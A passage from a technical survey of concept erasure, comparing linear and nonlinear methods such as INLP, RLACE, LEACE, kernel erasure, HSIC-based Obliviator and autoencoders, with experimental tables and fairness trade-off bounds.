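|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.37 s / 100 min | 72% / 72% / 52% | 40 / 18 / 1 |
| Biographies, averaged word vectors | 0.16 s / 7 min | 75% / 76% / 71% | 20 / 12 / 9 |
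| Biographies, BERT | 0.35 s / 35 min | 80% / 78% / 69% | 21 / 9 / 6 |

INLP left smaller gaps on all three, but on the tweets its classifier was barely better than guessing, and guessing produces no gap. SAL also needed fewer labels. When only 5,000 of 100,000 tweets had a race label, sentiment accuracy stayed within a point of the original after SAL and fell to 57–59% after INLP.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares RLACE with INLP at removing information about whether an answer is correct from five language models. Before removal, classifiers had an AUC between 0.77 and 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. RLACE lowered the AUC to between 0.48 and 0.51 for all five models, while 32 rounds of INLP left it between 0.58 and 0.75. However, correctness is binary, so subtracting the two means should have worked as well as RLACE.

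Closed-form solutions have made linear erasure fast enough for everyday work with documents. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) uses LEACE to stop document vectors from grouping texts by source or language instead of content. Among summaries of Swiss court cases, the direction of greatest variance separated German texts from French ones, and the two clusters merged after erasure. LEACE helped most on datasets where a single direction accounted for much of the variance. Deleting that direction outright helped less consistently and made the vectors considerably worse on a general benchmark.

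### Parts of speech in language models

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's vectors and measuring how much the model's performance drops. If the removal also damages other information, performance can drop even when the model doesn't use the property.

Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. With 18 tags, LEACE deletes 17 dimensions. INLP deleted 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always choosing the most common one. The two methods also lead to different conclusions about BERT. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

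Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated this kind of experiment with all three methods and used random deletions as a control. Fokkens and Sommerauer helped invent mean projection, so the comparison is independent of LEACE but not of mean projection. The table shows how often BERT still predicted the right word. Without any intervention, it did so 94.1% of the time.

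| Eraser | Grammatical relations (41 classes) | Fine parts of speech (45) | Coarse parts of speech (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |

INLP used 779 projections to remove the grammatical relations, although BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so it probably left little of the original information. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered accuracy even more, so the INLP result is no evidence that BERT relies on grammatical relations. Mean projection and LEACE used one direction per class. Deleting that many random directions left accuracy at about 94%, so the drop with these methods is at least partly due to removing the property itself.

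The same researchers also gave BERT the correct labels back as an extra input. Accuracy returned to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, and to between 87% and 97% after INLP. They consider mean projection and LEACE nearly equivalent and recommend trying the simpler mean projection first. But LEACE hid the properties about equally well and preserved three to seven points more of BERT's accuracy, which favours LEACE when preserving accuracy is important.

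### Erasing at every layer

A later layer can recompute an attribute that an eraser has removed from an earlier layer. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), LEACE removed a measure of an object's spatial extent from a model's internal vectors, leaving a maximum covariance of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Within one attention sub-layer, a linear classifier could read off the measure almost as well as before. LEACE's guarantee applied to the average of an image's token vectors, but the individual token vectors still held the information the next sub-layer needed to recompute the measure.

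Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE to every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit the eraser for the first layer, pass the edited vectors to the second, fit the next eraser there, and so on. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model would not work, because each edit changes what the later layers receive.

They scrubbed parts of speech from seven language models and measured how well the models still predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. These are four of the seven:

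| Model | Unedited | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on part-of-speech information, and that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate this reliance. LEACE also leads to an overestimate. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models predicted text worse than a table of token frequencies would, and losing parts of speech shouldn't make a model that bad. Some of the increase in prediction error probably comes from feeding each layer vectors unlike any it received in training. The comparison between the two methods is also slightly uneven, because LEACE restores the mean of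 the vectors and their version of SAL does not.

With LEACE, the vectors in some models also grew from layer to layer until the computation overflowed. An oblique projection such as LEACE can lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the two-dimensional example, LEACE moves (2, −2) to (3.2, −0.8), which is 17% longer. But the variance over the whole fitting data cannot grow in exact arithmetic, so the overflow probably came from rounding or poor covariance estimates.

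The remedy was to blend LEACE's matrix with SAL's whenever the total variance increased. The blend still erases completely because both matrices send the columns of the cross-covariance matrix to zero. The blends in RLACE's relaxed game, by contrast, average projections that delete different directions.

### Steering vectors

People who work with language models often use a simpler method without thinking of it as erasure. They compute a steering vector, which is the difference between a model's average internal state when a concept is present and its average internal state when the concept is absent. Adding the vector during generation strengthens the concept, and projecting it out suppresses the concept.

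Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, prove that projecting out a steering vector of length one is exactly LEACE when the internal states have mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, so mean projection and LEACE are the same in whitened coordinates. Real internal states rarely meet these conditions. For centred states, projecting out the steering vector still achieves linear guardedness, but it changes the states more than necessary, as mean projection does in the example.

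They also find the smallest edit that swaps a binary concept for its opposite. It subtracts twice what LEACE subtracts. In the example, this swaps the women's and men's means, and since every point moves twice as far, the mean squared change is four times as large, or 6.4. Their more general method handles pairs of concepts that do not divide the whole dataset between them.

### What the game still offers

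Ravfogel and colleagues note that RLACE also works with other convex losses, such as the hinge loss of support vector machines. For a binary attribute, changing the loss gains nothing, because once the class means are equal, no linear classifier can beat a constant prediction under any convex loss. The choice of loss matters when the eraser cannot remove everything. If hiding 28 professions takes 27 dimensions but only five can be removed, SAL removes the five with the largest covariances, whereas a multi-class version of RLACE could look for the five whose removal most increases a classifier's cross-entropy.

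A minimax game can also include extra constraints, although some constrained problems have closed-form solutions too. Sadeghi and colleagues' eigenvalue method accounts for the task, and *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a constraint to LEACE that preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label.

The strongest remaining case for an adversarial game is joint training, where the encoder keeps changing and a single computation is not enough. Closed-form solutions can still help here. In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) recompute a linear eraser from every batch and train the encoder through it by gradient descent, without an adversary. Belrose and colleagues also suggest building concept scrubbing into training, but they don't know whether the encoder would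 then learn to store the attribute in a nonlinear form.

Exact erasure can remove too much, as the same medical study shows. Tello Ayala and colleagues want to know what information a model extracts from raw patient data beyond the features that doctors use, so their Z is a whole vector of expert features. In one constructed example, the raw and expert vectors have four coordinates each, with correlations of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 between matching coordinates. The cross-covariance matrix then has full rank, so any linear map that sends its columns to zero sends every raw vector to zero. They instead delete only the directions whose correlation with Z exceeds a threshold. This preserves the weakly related features, but the result is no longer linearly guarded.

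### Estimating the means from a sample

The theorem is about population means, and an eraser has only a sample. He and colleagues estimate how much this matters for a binary attribute in whitened coordinates. With n examples, a share p of them positive, each coordinate of the estimated mean difference has an error with variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). The eraser deletes the estimated direction, so the part of the true difference perpendicular to it survives. In d dimensions, the squared length of what survives is about

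$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p\,(1-p)}$$

This doesn't depend on how far apart the groups were originally, as long as that distance is large compared with the error. Removing information from data with many dimensions and few labels can therefore leave a usable signal. For normally distributed groups, He and colleagues calculate the AUC of an attacker who knows exactly where the remainder lies. It is about 0.53 with 300 dimensions and 100,000 examples, as in RLACE's biography experiment. A real attacker does worse because they also have to estimate the remainder.

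*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* measured the leakage directly. Its artificial data had 1,024 dimensions and an attribute that deleting a single known direction would remove. Mean projection estimated that direction from samples of different sizes:

| Examples used to fit the eraser | Attacker's AUC afterwards |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 0.68 |
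| 4,000 | 0.62 |
| 8,000 | 0.57 |

For 8,000 examples and equally common classes, the calculation by He and colleagues gives 0.69, which is above the measured value, as expected. LEACE has the same weakness. On two real datasets, attackers' AUC fell from about 0.9 when LEACE had 100 examples to between 0.63 and 0.65 when it had several thousand. RLACE and INLP also estimate their directions from samples, so this weakness is not a reason to return to the minimax game.

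Applying an eraser to the data used to fit it can leave the labels recoverable. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, proves that mean projection leaves each point slightly closer to the other group's mean than to the mean of the rest of its own group. The projection gives the two groups in the sample exactly the same mean. If the groups are women and men, for example, leaving out one woman shifts the mean of the remaining women away from her, while the men's mean stays where it is, so she is closer to the men's mean. A classifier that assigns each left-out point to the nearest group mean is therefore wrong every time, and reversing its predictions recovers the labels.

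Johansson then ran INLP on product reviews and on random vectors unrelated to their labels. In both cases, points tended to end up next to points of the opposite class. An algorithm that groups dissimilar points together could often recover the original labels perfectly, most easily when there were far more dimensions than examples. The labels of the random vectors had not been predictable before, so INLP had added information about them to the data.

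This matters most to someone who wants to publish an edited dataset. Johansson's remedy is to fit the eraser on separate examples and leave those out of the published set. But there must be enough of these examples to estimate the means well, which is hard when labels are scarce.

### Nonlinear attackers

More data doesn't help against nonlinear attackers. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, a network with one hidden layer still predicted gender from word vectors with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection and 85.0% after 35 rounds of INLP, so the extra deletions gave no added protection. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), LEACE lowered an attacker's accuracy on an attribute of tweets only from 88.0% to 84.5%, while two nonlinear erasers lowered it to about 54%. LEACE reduced task accuracy by a tenth of a point, and the nonlinear erasers reduced it by about two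 points.

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) extends LEACE so that the classes have the same covariance matrix as well as the same mean, which defeats quadratic attackers. The basic form of this extension applies a different map to each class, so the shape of the edited data can reveal the class.

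## Removal that holds against nonlinear classifiers

In the four-cluster example, gender depends on the product x₁x₂, which no linear rule can compute. If that product were its own coordinate, a linear eraser could delete it. Kernel methods provide such coordinates implicitly.

### The linear game in a kernel's feature space

A kernel κ(x, y) is a similarity function that equals the inner product of two longer vectors, Φ(x) and Φ(y). In two dimensions, the quadratic kernel (xᵀy)² corresponds to Φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), Φ(x) has infinitely many coordinates. An algorithm that uses its data only through inner products can work in the feature space defined by Φ just by evaluating κ.

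Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, apply this to RLACE's game in three steps:

1. Approximate the feature space. The exact kernel game would take time proportional to N⁴ for N examples, so they give each vector 1,024 features, computed from a low-rank approximation of the matrix of similarities.
2. Play RLACE's game on these features and delete one direction with a projection P.
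3. Train a network f that turns each original vector x into a new vector of the same size whose features match the edited ones. Its loss is

$$\lVert P\Phi(x)-\Phi(f(x))\rVert^2+\lVert (I-P)\,\Phi(f(x))\rVert^2$$

The second term penalizes anything left along the deleted direction.

The third step, which looks for a pre-image, can undo the second. With the quadratic kernel, every woman in the four-cluster example has features (1, √2, 1) and every man has (1, −√2, 1). Deleting the middle feature leaves (1, 0, 1) for everyone, which hides gender completely. But no point in the plane has these features, because x₁x₂ can't be zero when x₁² and x₂² are both 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the lowest possible loss, so a network can minimize the loss by sending all women to the first and all men to the second. Even a linear classifier could then predict gender.

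Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on gender in GloVe word vectors. Before erasure, attackers were more than 99% accurate with every kernel. After erasure, attackers with the same kernel and settings as the eraser averaged 59% accuracy for polynomial kernels, 69% for Gaussian kernels and 75% for Laplace kernels, which resemble Gaussian kernels but use absolute distances. They averaged 49% for sigmoid kernels and for an equal mixture of all the kernels, but those two results mean little because attackers with these kernels also scored 49% after linear erasure.

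The protection did not transfer to other attackers. A polynomial attacker with different settings from the eraser's predicted gender with 98% accuracy, and a network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used. The researchers had hypothesised that a single kernel would capture gender exhaustively, but they concluded that none of those they tried does. The edits did little damage. On the biographies, a Gaussian-kernel eraser lowered profession accuracy from 76.9% to 74.2%.

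### Rate-distortion methods

Another approach drops the attribute classifier and optimizes a formula that says how mixed the classes are. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, take theirs from data compression. For n erased vectors of dimension d, stored as the rows of a matrix X′, the rate is

$$R(X')=\tfrac12\log_2\det\Big(I+\frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2}X'^{\top}X'\Big)$$

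For normally distributed vectors with mean zero, this is the number of bits per vector needed to store them with an error of about ε. It is large when the vectors spread out in many directions.

FaRM trains a network to maximize the overall rate R(X′) plus the average rate within each class of Z. High rates within the classes make vectors of the same class dissimilar, and a high overall rate is meant to preserve other information. The network scales all vectors to the same length because it could otherwise raise the rate by enlarging them. If task labels are available, a second version minimizes the task loss while keeping the rate within classes high and the overall rate low, which pushes the classes to overlap.

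Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, extend this to attributes that are numbers or vectors, such as age. Their method, KRaM, uses a matrix K that records how similar each pair of examples is in Z, and maximizes

$$\tfrac12\log_2\det\Big(I+\frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2}\,(X'X'^{\top})\odot K\Big)-\lambda\,\big|R(X')-R(X)\big|$$

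where ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. For a categorical attribute, K is 1 for pairs in the same class and 0 for all others. The first term moves examples with similar Z apart. The second keeps the overall rate near its original value. Without it, the whole space could expand and leave the classes spread out but still separable. If the researchers instead pushed the overall rate down, all the vectors would bunch together and lose their other information.

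Neither objective guarantees erasure, even at its optimum. Suppose women's vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and men's are (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each class is as spread out as vectors of length one can be in two dimensions, so both objectives are already at their maximum and changing the vectors can't improve them. But a linear classifier can still identify gender perfectly, because x₁ + x₂ is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. The objectives miss this because the rate depends only on averages of products of coordinates, which are the same for a set of vectors and its mirror image through the origin. Any protection these methods give in practice therefore has to be shown by experiment.

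### Density matching

A measure that also registers such differences is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It compares the class means in a kernel's feature space:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X')\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X')\mid Z=0]\,\big\rVert^2$$

With the ordinary inner product as the kernel, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is the squared distance between the class means, so it is zero exactly when linear guardedness holds. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two classes have identical distributions, which makes X′ independent of Z. Kernels with this property are called characteristic.

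MMD also explains what goes wrong in kernelized erasure. Deleting the mean difference in a Gaussian kernel's feature space makes the class means there equal. If every edited feature vector had an exact pre-image, those pre-images would have an MMD of zero, and no attacker could do better than guessing. Exact pre-images generally don't exist, so it is more direct to adjust the output vectors until their MMD is small.

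In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Antoine Saillenfest and Pirmin Lemberger do this with an orthogonal projection that keeps r dimensions, where r is chosen by the user. Their better version has two stages:

1. Delete the directions that separate the class means, as in linear erasure.
2. Within the remaining space, use gradient descent to find an r-dimensional projection with low MMD, then round the result to an exact projection.

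Without the first stage, strong linear differences survived. On word vectors, an attacker could still predict gender with 57.3% accuracy when the one-stage version kept 75 of the 300 dimensions. The attacker's accuracy fell to 51.8% with the two-stage version, even though it kept 125 dimensions.

They compared the two-stage method with their own implementations of FaRM and KRaM on frozen BERT vectors of the biographies, using standard neural networks as attackers:

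| Eraser | Attacker on gender | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time. With 150 dimensions, density matching hides gender slightly better than KRaM and keeps profession accuracy 14 points higher. All of these erasers reduce profession accuracy far more than linear ones, which lower it by only a point or two on the same data.

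A projection can delete information but can't rearrange it, and this restriction worsens its results on the tweets. With 15 dimensions left, an attacker still predicted race with 57.2% accuracy, and sentiment accuracy was 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM, which use nonlinear networks, both did better, with 53.7% accuracy for race and 73.9% for sentiment.

### HSIC and Obliviator

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, measures dependence between any two variables, including numbers and vectors. It takes the cross-covariance matrix between the kernel features of X′ and those of Z and adds up its squared entries. Given the n × n matrices K and L of similarities between examples in X′ and in Z, the usual estimate is

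$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH),\qquad H=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}$$

where H subtracts the means. For a binary attribute in one-hot form, with a share p of examples in one class, HSIC equals 2p²(1 − p)² times MMD². It is therefore zero under the same condition, and with characteristic kernels that condition is independence.

Obliviator, the method in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, uses HSIC both to hide Z and to preserve everything else. It alternates two steps for several rounds:

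1. Train a small network to lower the HSIC between its output and Z. The loss also rewards high HSIC between the output and the original vectors, the current round's input and, if task labels are available, Y.
2. Find smooth functions of the output that covary strongly with the same things but not at all with Z, by solving an eigenvalue problem. Their values become the next round's input.

The second step brings out useful information that the first step might otherwise discard. Akbari and colleagues tried a single round with a network of one or four hidden layers. Accuracy on both gender and profession fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before gender was hidden.

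Their attackers were stronger than those in most earlier work. They trained a network with two hidden layers three times and support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel under seven settings, then reported the highest of the ten accuracies. After a single round with the four-layer network, the attacking networks did no better than guessing, but one support vector machine was about 80% accurate. When they used the eigenvalue step to reduce the dimension of the vectors, the attacking networks became about as accurate as the support vector machine.

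Only Obliviator reduced these attackers to guessing on all three main datasets. On frozen BERT vectors, the best earlier method left attackers 8 points above guessing for gender in the biographies, and 9 and 12 points above for race in two sets of tweets. On fine-tuned BERT, the gaps were 12 to 14 points. FaRM and KRaM were among the methods tested, so the weaker attackers in the comparison with density matching may have made them look more effective than they are.

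Obliviator works in rounds, so it produces a curve of task accuracy against leakage. The table gives points on four of these curves for DeepMoji's tweet vectors. The columns differ in how strongly race and sentiment are correlated. In the last column, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones are in African-American English.

| Accuracy on race | Sentiment, 50/50 | 60/40 | 70/30 | 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
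| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Hiding race lowers sentiment accuracy by less than one point on balanced data, but by almost 15 points with the 80/20 split. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to the skewed sample giving a biased estimate of the true dependence. But sentiment does predict race in the skewed sample, so even a perfect estimate would lead the eraser to hide sentiment.

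Removing the last of the information also takes the longest. On the frozen biography representations, without task labels, lowering the attackers' accuracy from 99.4% to 60% took about 160 seconds, and lowering it from 60% to chance took another 324 seconds.

Results were better with newer language models. Obliviator hid gender in DeepSeek's vectors with only a mild loss of profession accuracy when profession labels were available during erasure. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the large loss of accuracy on BERT comes from how BERT entangles gender with profession, and does not necessarily reflect a real-world link between the two.

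### An autoencoder that receives the attribute separately

Simai and colleagues still use HSIC to hide Z but object to using it to preserve information. Multiplying a vector by a small nonzero constant loses no information, yet HSIC with a fixed kernel falls towards zero. A representation with a higher HSIC can therefore contain less information. Obliviator normalizes its vectors, which prevents this simple case but does not make HSIC equivalent to information in general.

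They preserve information by reconstruction instead. An encoder e turns X into a code X′ = e(X), and a decoder d tries to rebuild X from the code and the true Z. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X-d(X',Z)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X',Z)$$

The decoder receives Z separately, so the code doesn't need to contain it. Both networks minimize the same loss, so there is no adversary, and training uses no task labels. Scaling each 512-dimensional code to length one before computing HSIC prevents the encoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking the code.

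The theorem concerns an ideal case. Suppose X is determined by Z and some other content U, that U is independent of Z, and that X determines both. If the decoder reconstructs X perfectly and the code is exactly independent of Z, then

$$I(X;X')=H(X\mid Z)=H(U)$$

and no other code that is a function of X and independent of Z contains more information about X.

The proof is short. The code is a function of X and is independent of Z, so the chain rule for mutual information gives

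$$I(X;X')=I(X;X'\mid Z)=H(X\mid Z)-H(X\mid X',Z)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains once the code and Z are known. It can't be negative, so H(X | Z) is the most that any such code can preserve, and perfect reconstruction makes the term zero. U and Z need to be independent only for H(X | Z) to equal H(U). Strictly, the theorem covers discrete variables, whereas real vectors are continuous.

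On the biographies, the code preserved much more about profession than Obliviator's output did at similar levels of leakage:

| Language model | Attacker on gender | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The lower figure for Obliviator is without profession labels and the higher one is with them, while the autoencoder never uses them. On the tweets, the autoencoder matched the labelled version of Obliviator when the task was to detect mentions, and beat it on sentiment when leakage was low. The autoencoder also trained about twice as fast. The figures for both methods come from the best of five runs, so a typical run would be somewhat worse.

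### Do the theorem's premises hold?

The first premise is that Z is independent of all other content. In the biographies, profession is correlated with gender, so U cannot simply be profession. The theorem can still apply to a different U, but its conclusion can then be useless.

Suppose women and men are equally common, 80% of the women are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and the proportions are reversed for men. Let the code record only whether each person has the more common profession for their gender. The code is "yes" for 80% of each gender, so it is independent of gender, and the code and gender together determine profession exactly. Every premise of the theorem holds, and the code contains as much information as the theorem allows. But half the people with a "yes" are nurses and half are surgeons, and the same is true of those with a "no", so the code alone is no help in predicting profession.

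The theorem therefore guarantees an amount of information, but not that it is the information anyone wants. Real codes clearly do better than this one, since profession accuracy stays above 70%, though the theorem doesn't explain why.

Simai and colleagues tested what happens when the premise fails gradually. In a simulation where U consisted of three numbers, they made a four-valued Z depend increasingly on the first. Attackers' accuracy stayed at about 25%, which is chance. The code preserved the other two numbers almost perfectly and gradually lost the first, which is the desired result. However, the simulated X contained direct copies of all three numbers, which made the right content unusually easy to keep.

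Their experiment on the language model Qwen2.5-7B is a harder case. New attackers predicted whether a prompt was toxic with 86.8% accuracy from the model's original internal states. After the autoencoder had re-created every state as non-toxic, they were still 77.1% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. In this experiment, a prompt's topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so a code that preserves topic must also leak some information about toxicity.

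The second premise, perfect reconstruction, nearly holds on the biographies. When the decoder rebuilt BERT's vectors with the true gender, a new classifier predicted profession from them with 80.1% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for the original vectors. When the decoder rebuilt them all with the same gender, accuracy was still about 80%.

That result suggests that the leakage figures may understate how much information about gender remains in the codes. Vectors decoded with a constant gender depend only on the code, so the code must contain enough information to predict profession with 80% accuracy. Yet classifiers trained directly on the codes reached at most about 77% at any reported value of λ. Unless the decoding experiment used a weaker penalty, those classifiers missed some of the information about profession, and the gender attackers may have missed some about gender too. Training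 new gender attackers on the vectors decoded with a constant gender would help check this.

The third premise, exact independence, is false for the trained models. Simai and colleagues ran a permutation test on the tweets, which compares the HSIC of held-out codes with its value after shuffling the labels. If the codes were independent of race, the test would wrongly reject independence in about 1 of 20 samples. The table gives the number of rejections out of 20:

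| Task in the tweets | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Sentiment | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The original BERT vectors failed every time at every sample size. The remaining dependence is therefore weak, with HSIC at less than a sixtieth of its original value, but attackers can still use some of it. In the mention data, where guessing is right half the time, a four-layer network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy and a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%.

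### Measures compared with trained opponents

MMD and HSIC still involve an opponent, but they solve for it instead of training it. Both are determined by the functions in the kernel's feature space that best separate the classes, and a formula finds these functions anew for every batch. The opponent therefore can't fall behind the encoder, as a classifier trained one gradient step at a time can. Sadeghi and colleagues' kernel classifiers have the same advantage because they are also solved exactly.

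The opponent is limited to functions that are smooth at the scale of the kernel, however. For the four clusters and a Gaussian kernel of width σ,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\big(1-e^{-2/\sigma^2}\big)^2$$

This is 0.75 when σ is 1 and 0.0004 when σ is 10, although gender is perfectly predictable in both cases. With the wide kernel, an optimizer that also has to preserve information would gain almost nothing by hiding gender. If the kernel is too narrow, every example looks unlike every other, and the eraser fits random variation in the sample. Akbari and colleagues found that narrower kernels erased more aggressively, though results were similar over a reasonable range of widths. Saillenfest and Lemberger avoid relying on a single width by summing five Gaussian kernels, with widths from an eighth of the average distance between vectors to twice that distance.

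Sample size is the other constraint, because exact HSIC compares every pair of examples in a batch, so computation grows with the square of the batch size. Simai and colleagues use batches of 16,384 and approximate the Gaussian kernel with a finite number of random features. The approximation made no consistent difference to their results, but the approximate kernel is no longer characteristic, so an HSIC of zero would not prove independence.

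Unlike a dependence measure, a trained classifier can learn whatever features separate the classes, at any scale, and it accumulates evidence over the whole dataset rather than starting again with each batch. Its training can also get stuck, as it did for the networks that missed information a support vector machine could recover with 80% accuracy. A dependence measure is therefore a steadier adversary while the eraser is still changing, but trained classifiers of several kinds are a better test once the eraser is fixed.

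Most of the guarantees apply only at an ideal optimum. Zero MMD or HSIC implies independence only if the kernel is characteristic and the value is zero over the whole population, but training lowers a noisy estimate on a sample. The autoencoder's theorem has the same limitation, and Simai and colleagues say that their training may not reach the conditions it assumes. Akbari and colleagues call guaranteeing optimal nonlinear erasure an open problem.

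Two weaker guarantees do apply to trained models. The first bounds how much of U the autoencoder loses. If small errors in X cause errors at most L times as large in the recovered U, the mean squared error in U is at most L² times the model's actual reconstruction error. However, L is unknown for real language models, and the bound does not show whether Z is hidden. The second guarantee applies to two-stage density matching. The first stage makes the class means equal on the fitting data, and no later projection can separate them, so the finished eraser is linearly guarded on those data even if the second stage performs badly.

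## What removal costs and what it does not guarantee

Removing an attribute from a representation lowers accuracy when the attribute is correlated with the task label. Suppose 60% of the women and 30% of the men in a dataset are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. If the representation is independent of gender, any classifier that uses only this representation labels the same share of women and men as nurses. It can't match both groups' base rates of 60% and 30%, so it must mislabel some people.

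### A lower bound on errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, turn this into a bound. Let q be the share of each group that the classifier labels as nurses. If 60% of women are nurses and the classifier labels a share q, it must be wrong about at least |0.6 − q| of them. The same argument gives |q − 0.3| for men, so

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{women}}+\mathrm{Err}_{\text{men}}\;\ge\;|0.6-q|+|q-0.3|\;\ge\;0.3$$

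In general, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half the difference or more, here 15%. With q = 0.6, the classifier can classify every woman correctly but misclassifies at least 30% of men. With q = 0.45, it misclassifies at least 15% of each group. A larger encoder or more data can't reduce the errors below this bound, which applies even to a system given everyone's true profession.

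The bound applies to the sum of the groups' error rates, regardless of group size. If women are 90% of the dataset and all the errors are on men, overall accuracy can be 97% while the error rate for men is 30%.

When removal is imperfect, the lower bound on the sum of the two error rates falls by the demographic-parity gap. Madras and colleagues showed that this gap is at most the best attribute classifier's score. If no attribute classifier scores above 0.1, the two error rates still add up to at least 0.2.

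Zhao and Gordon tested this on the Adult data, where men's and women's base rates of high income differ by 0.197. They trained a network against a gender classifier attached to its last hidden layer. The last column below is the base-rate difference minus the parity gap:

| Weight of the adversarial term | Overall error | Parity gap | Sum of the two error rates | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
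| None | 15.7% | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

Most of the parity gap disappeared, while overall accuracy fell by about one point. The bound had little effect because the original classifier was already making far more errors than the bound requires. The bound also doesn't explain the jump in the last row, since the gap hardly changed. The network probably lost information about income as well because so much weight was placed on hiding gender.

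Zhao and Gordon also prove that independence can bring the two groups' error rates closer, provided the labels contain little noise and the same decision rule is best for both groups. In their experiment this benefit was small. The difference in error rates fell from 11.5 points to 10.6 and then rose to 11.2 at the highest weight.

### Why conditioning on the task label changes the bound

The bound comes from requiring independence over the whole population. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, instead require the representation to have the same distribution for female and male nurses, and likewise for female and male surgeons. The distribution can still differ between women and men overall, because a larger share of the women are nurses.

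Any classifier on such a representation satisfies equalized odds, so it has one true positive rate t and one false positive rate f for both groups. It labels f + 0.6(t − f) of women and f + 0.3(t − f) of men as nurses, a gap of 0.3(t − f). Assuming t is at least f, subtracting this gap from the base-rate difference gives a new lower bound:

$$0.3-0.3(t-f)\;=\;0.3\,\big[(1-t)+f\big]$$

A perfect classifier has t = 1 and f = 0, so the bound is zero. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the bound is 0.06, well below the actual sum of the error rates, 0.2. The bound no longer rules out high accuracy, although Zhao and colleagues' description of it as vanishing is exactly true only for a perfect classifier.

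Conditioning doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because a constant representation meets the requirement. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the task classifier to minimize the sum of its false positive and false negative rates. Under equalized odds, neither group's error rate can exceed this sum. They also use two attribute classifiers, one for each value of the task label. On a balanced dataset, their method gave better accuracy than existing ways of learning fair representations. On an imbalanced one, it was the only method that equalized the groups' error rates, but its accuracy was lower.

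Conditional removal is less suitable for privacy, because a representation that preserves profession must reveal at least as much about gender as the profession itself does. If the example has as many women as men, guessing "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon is right 65% of the time.

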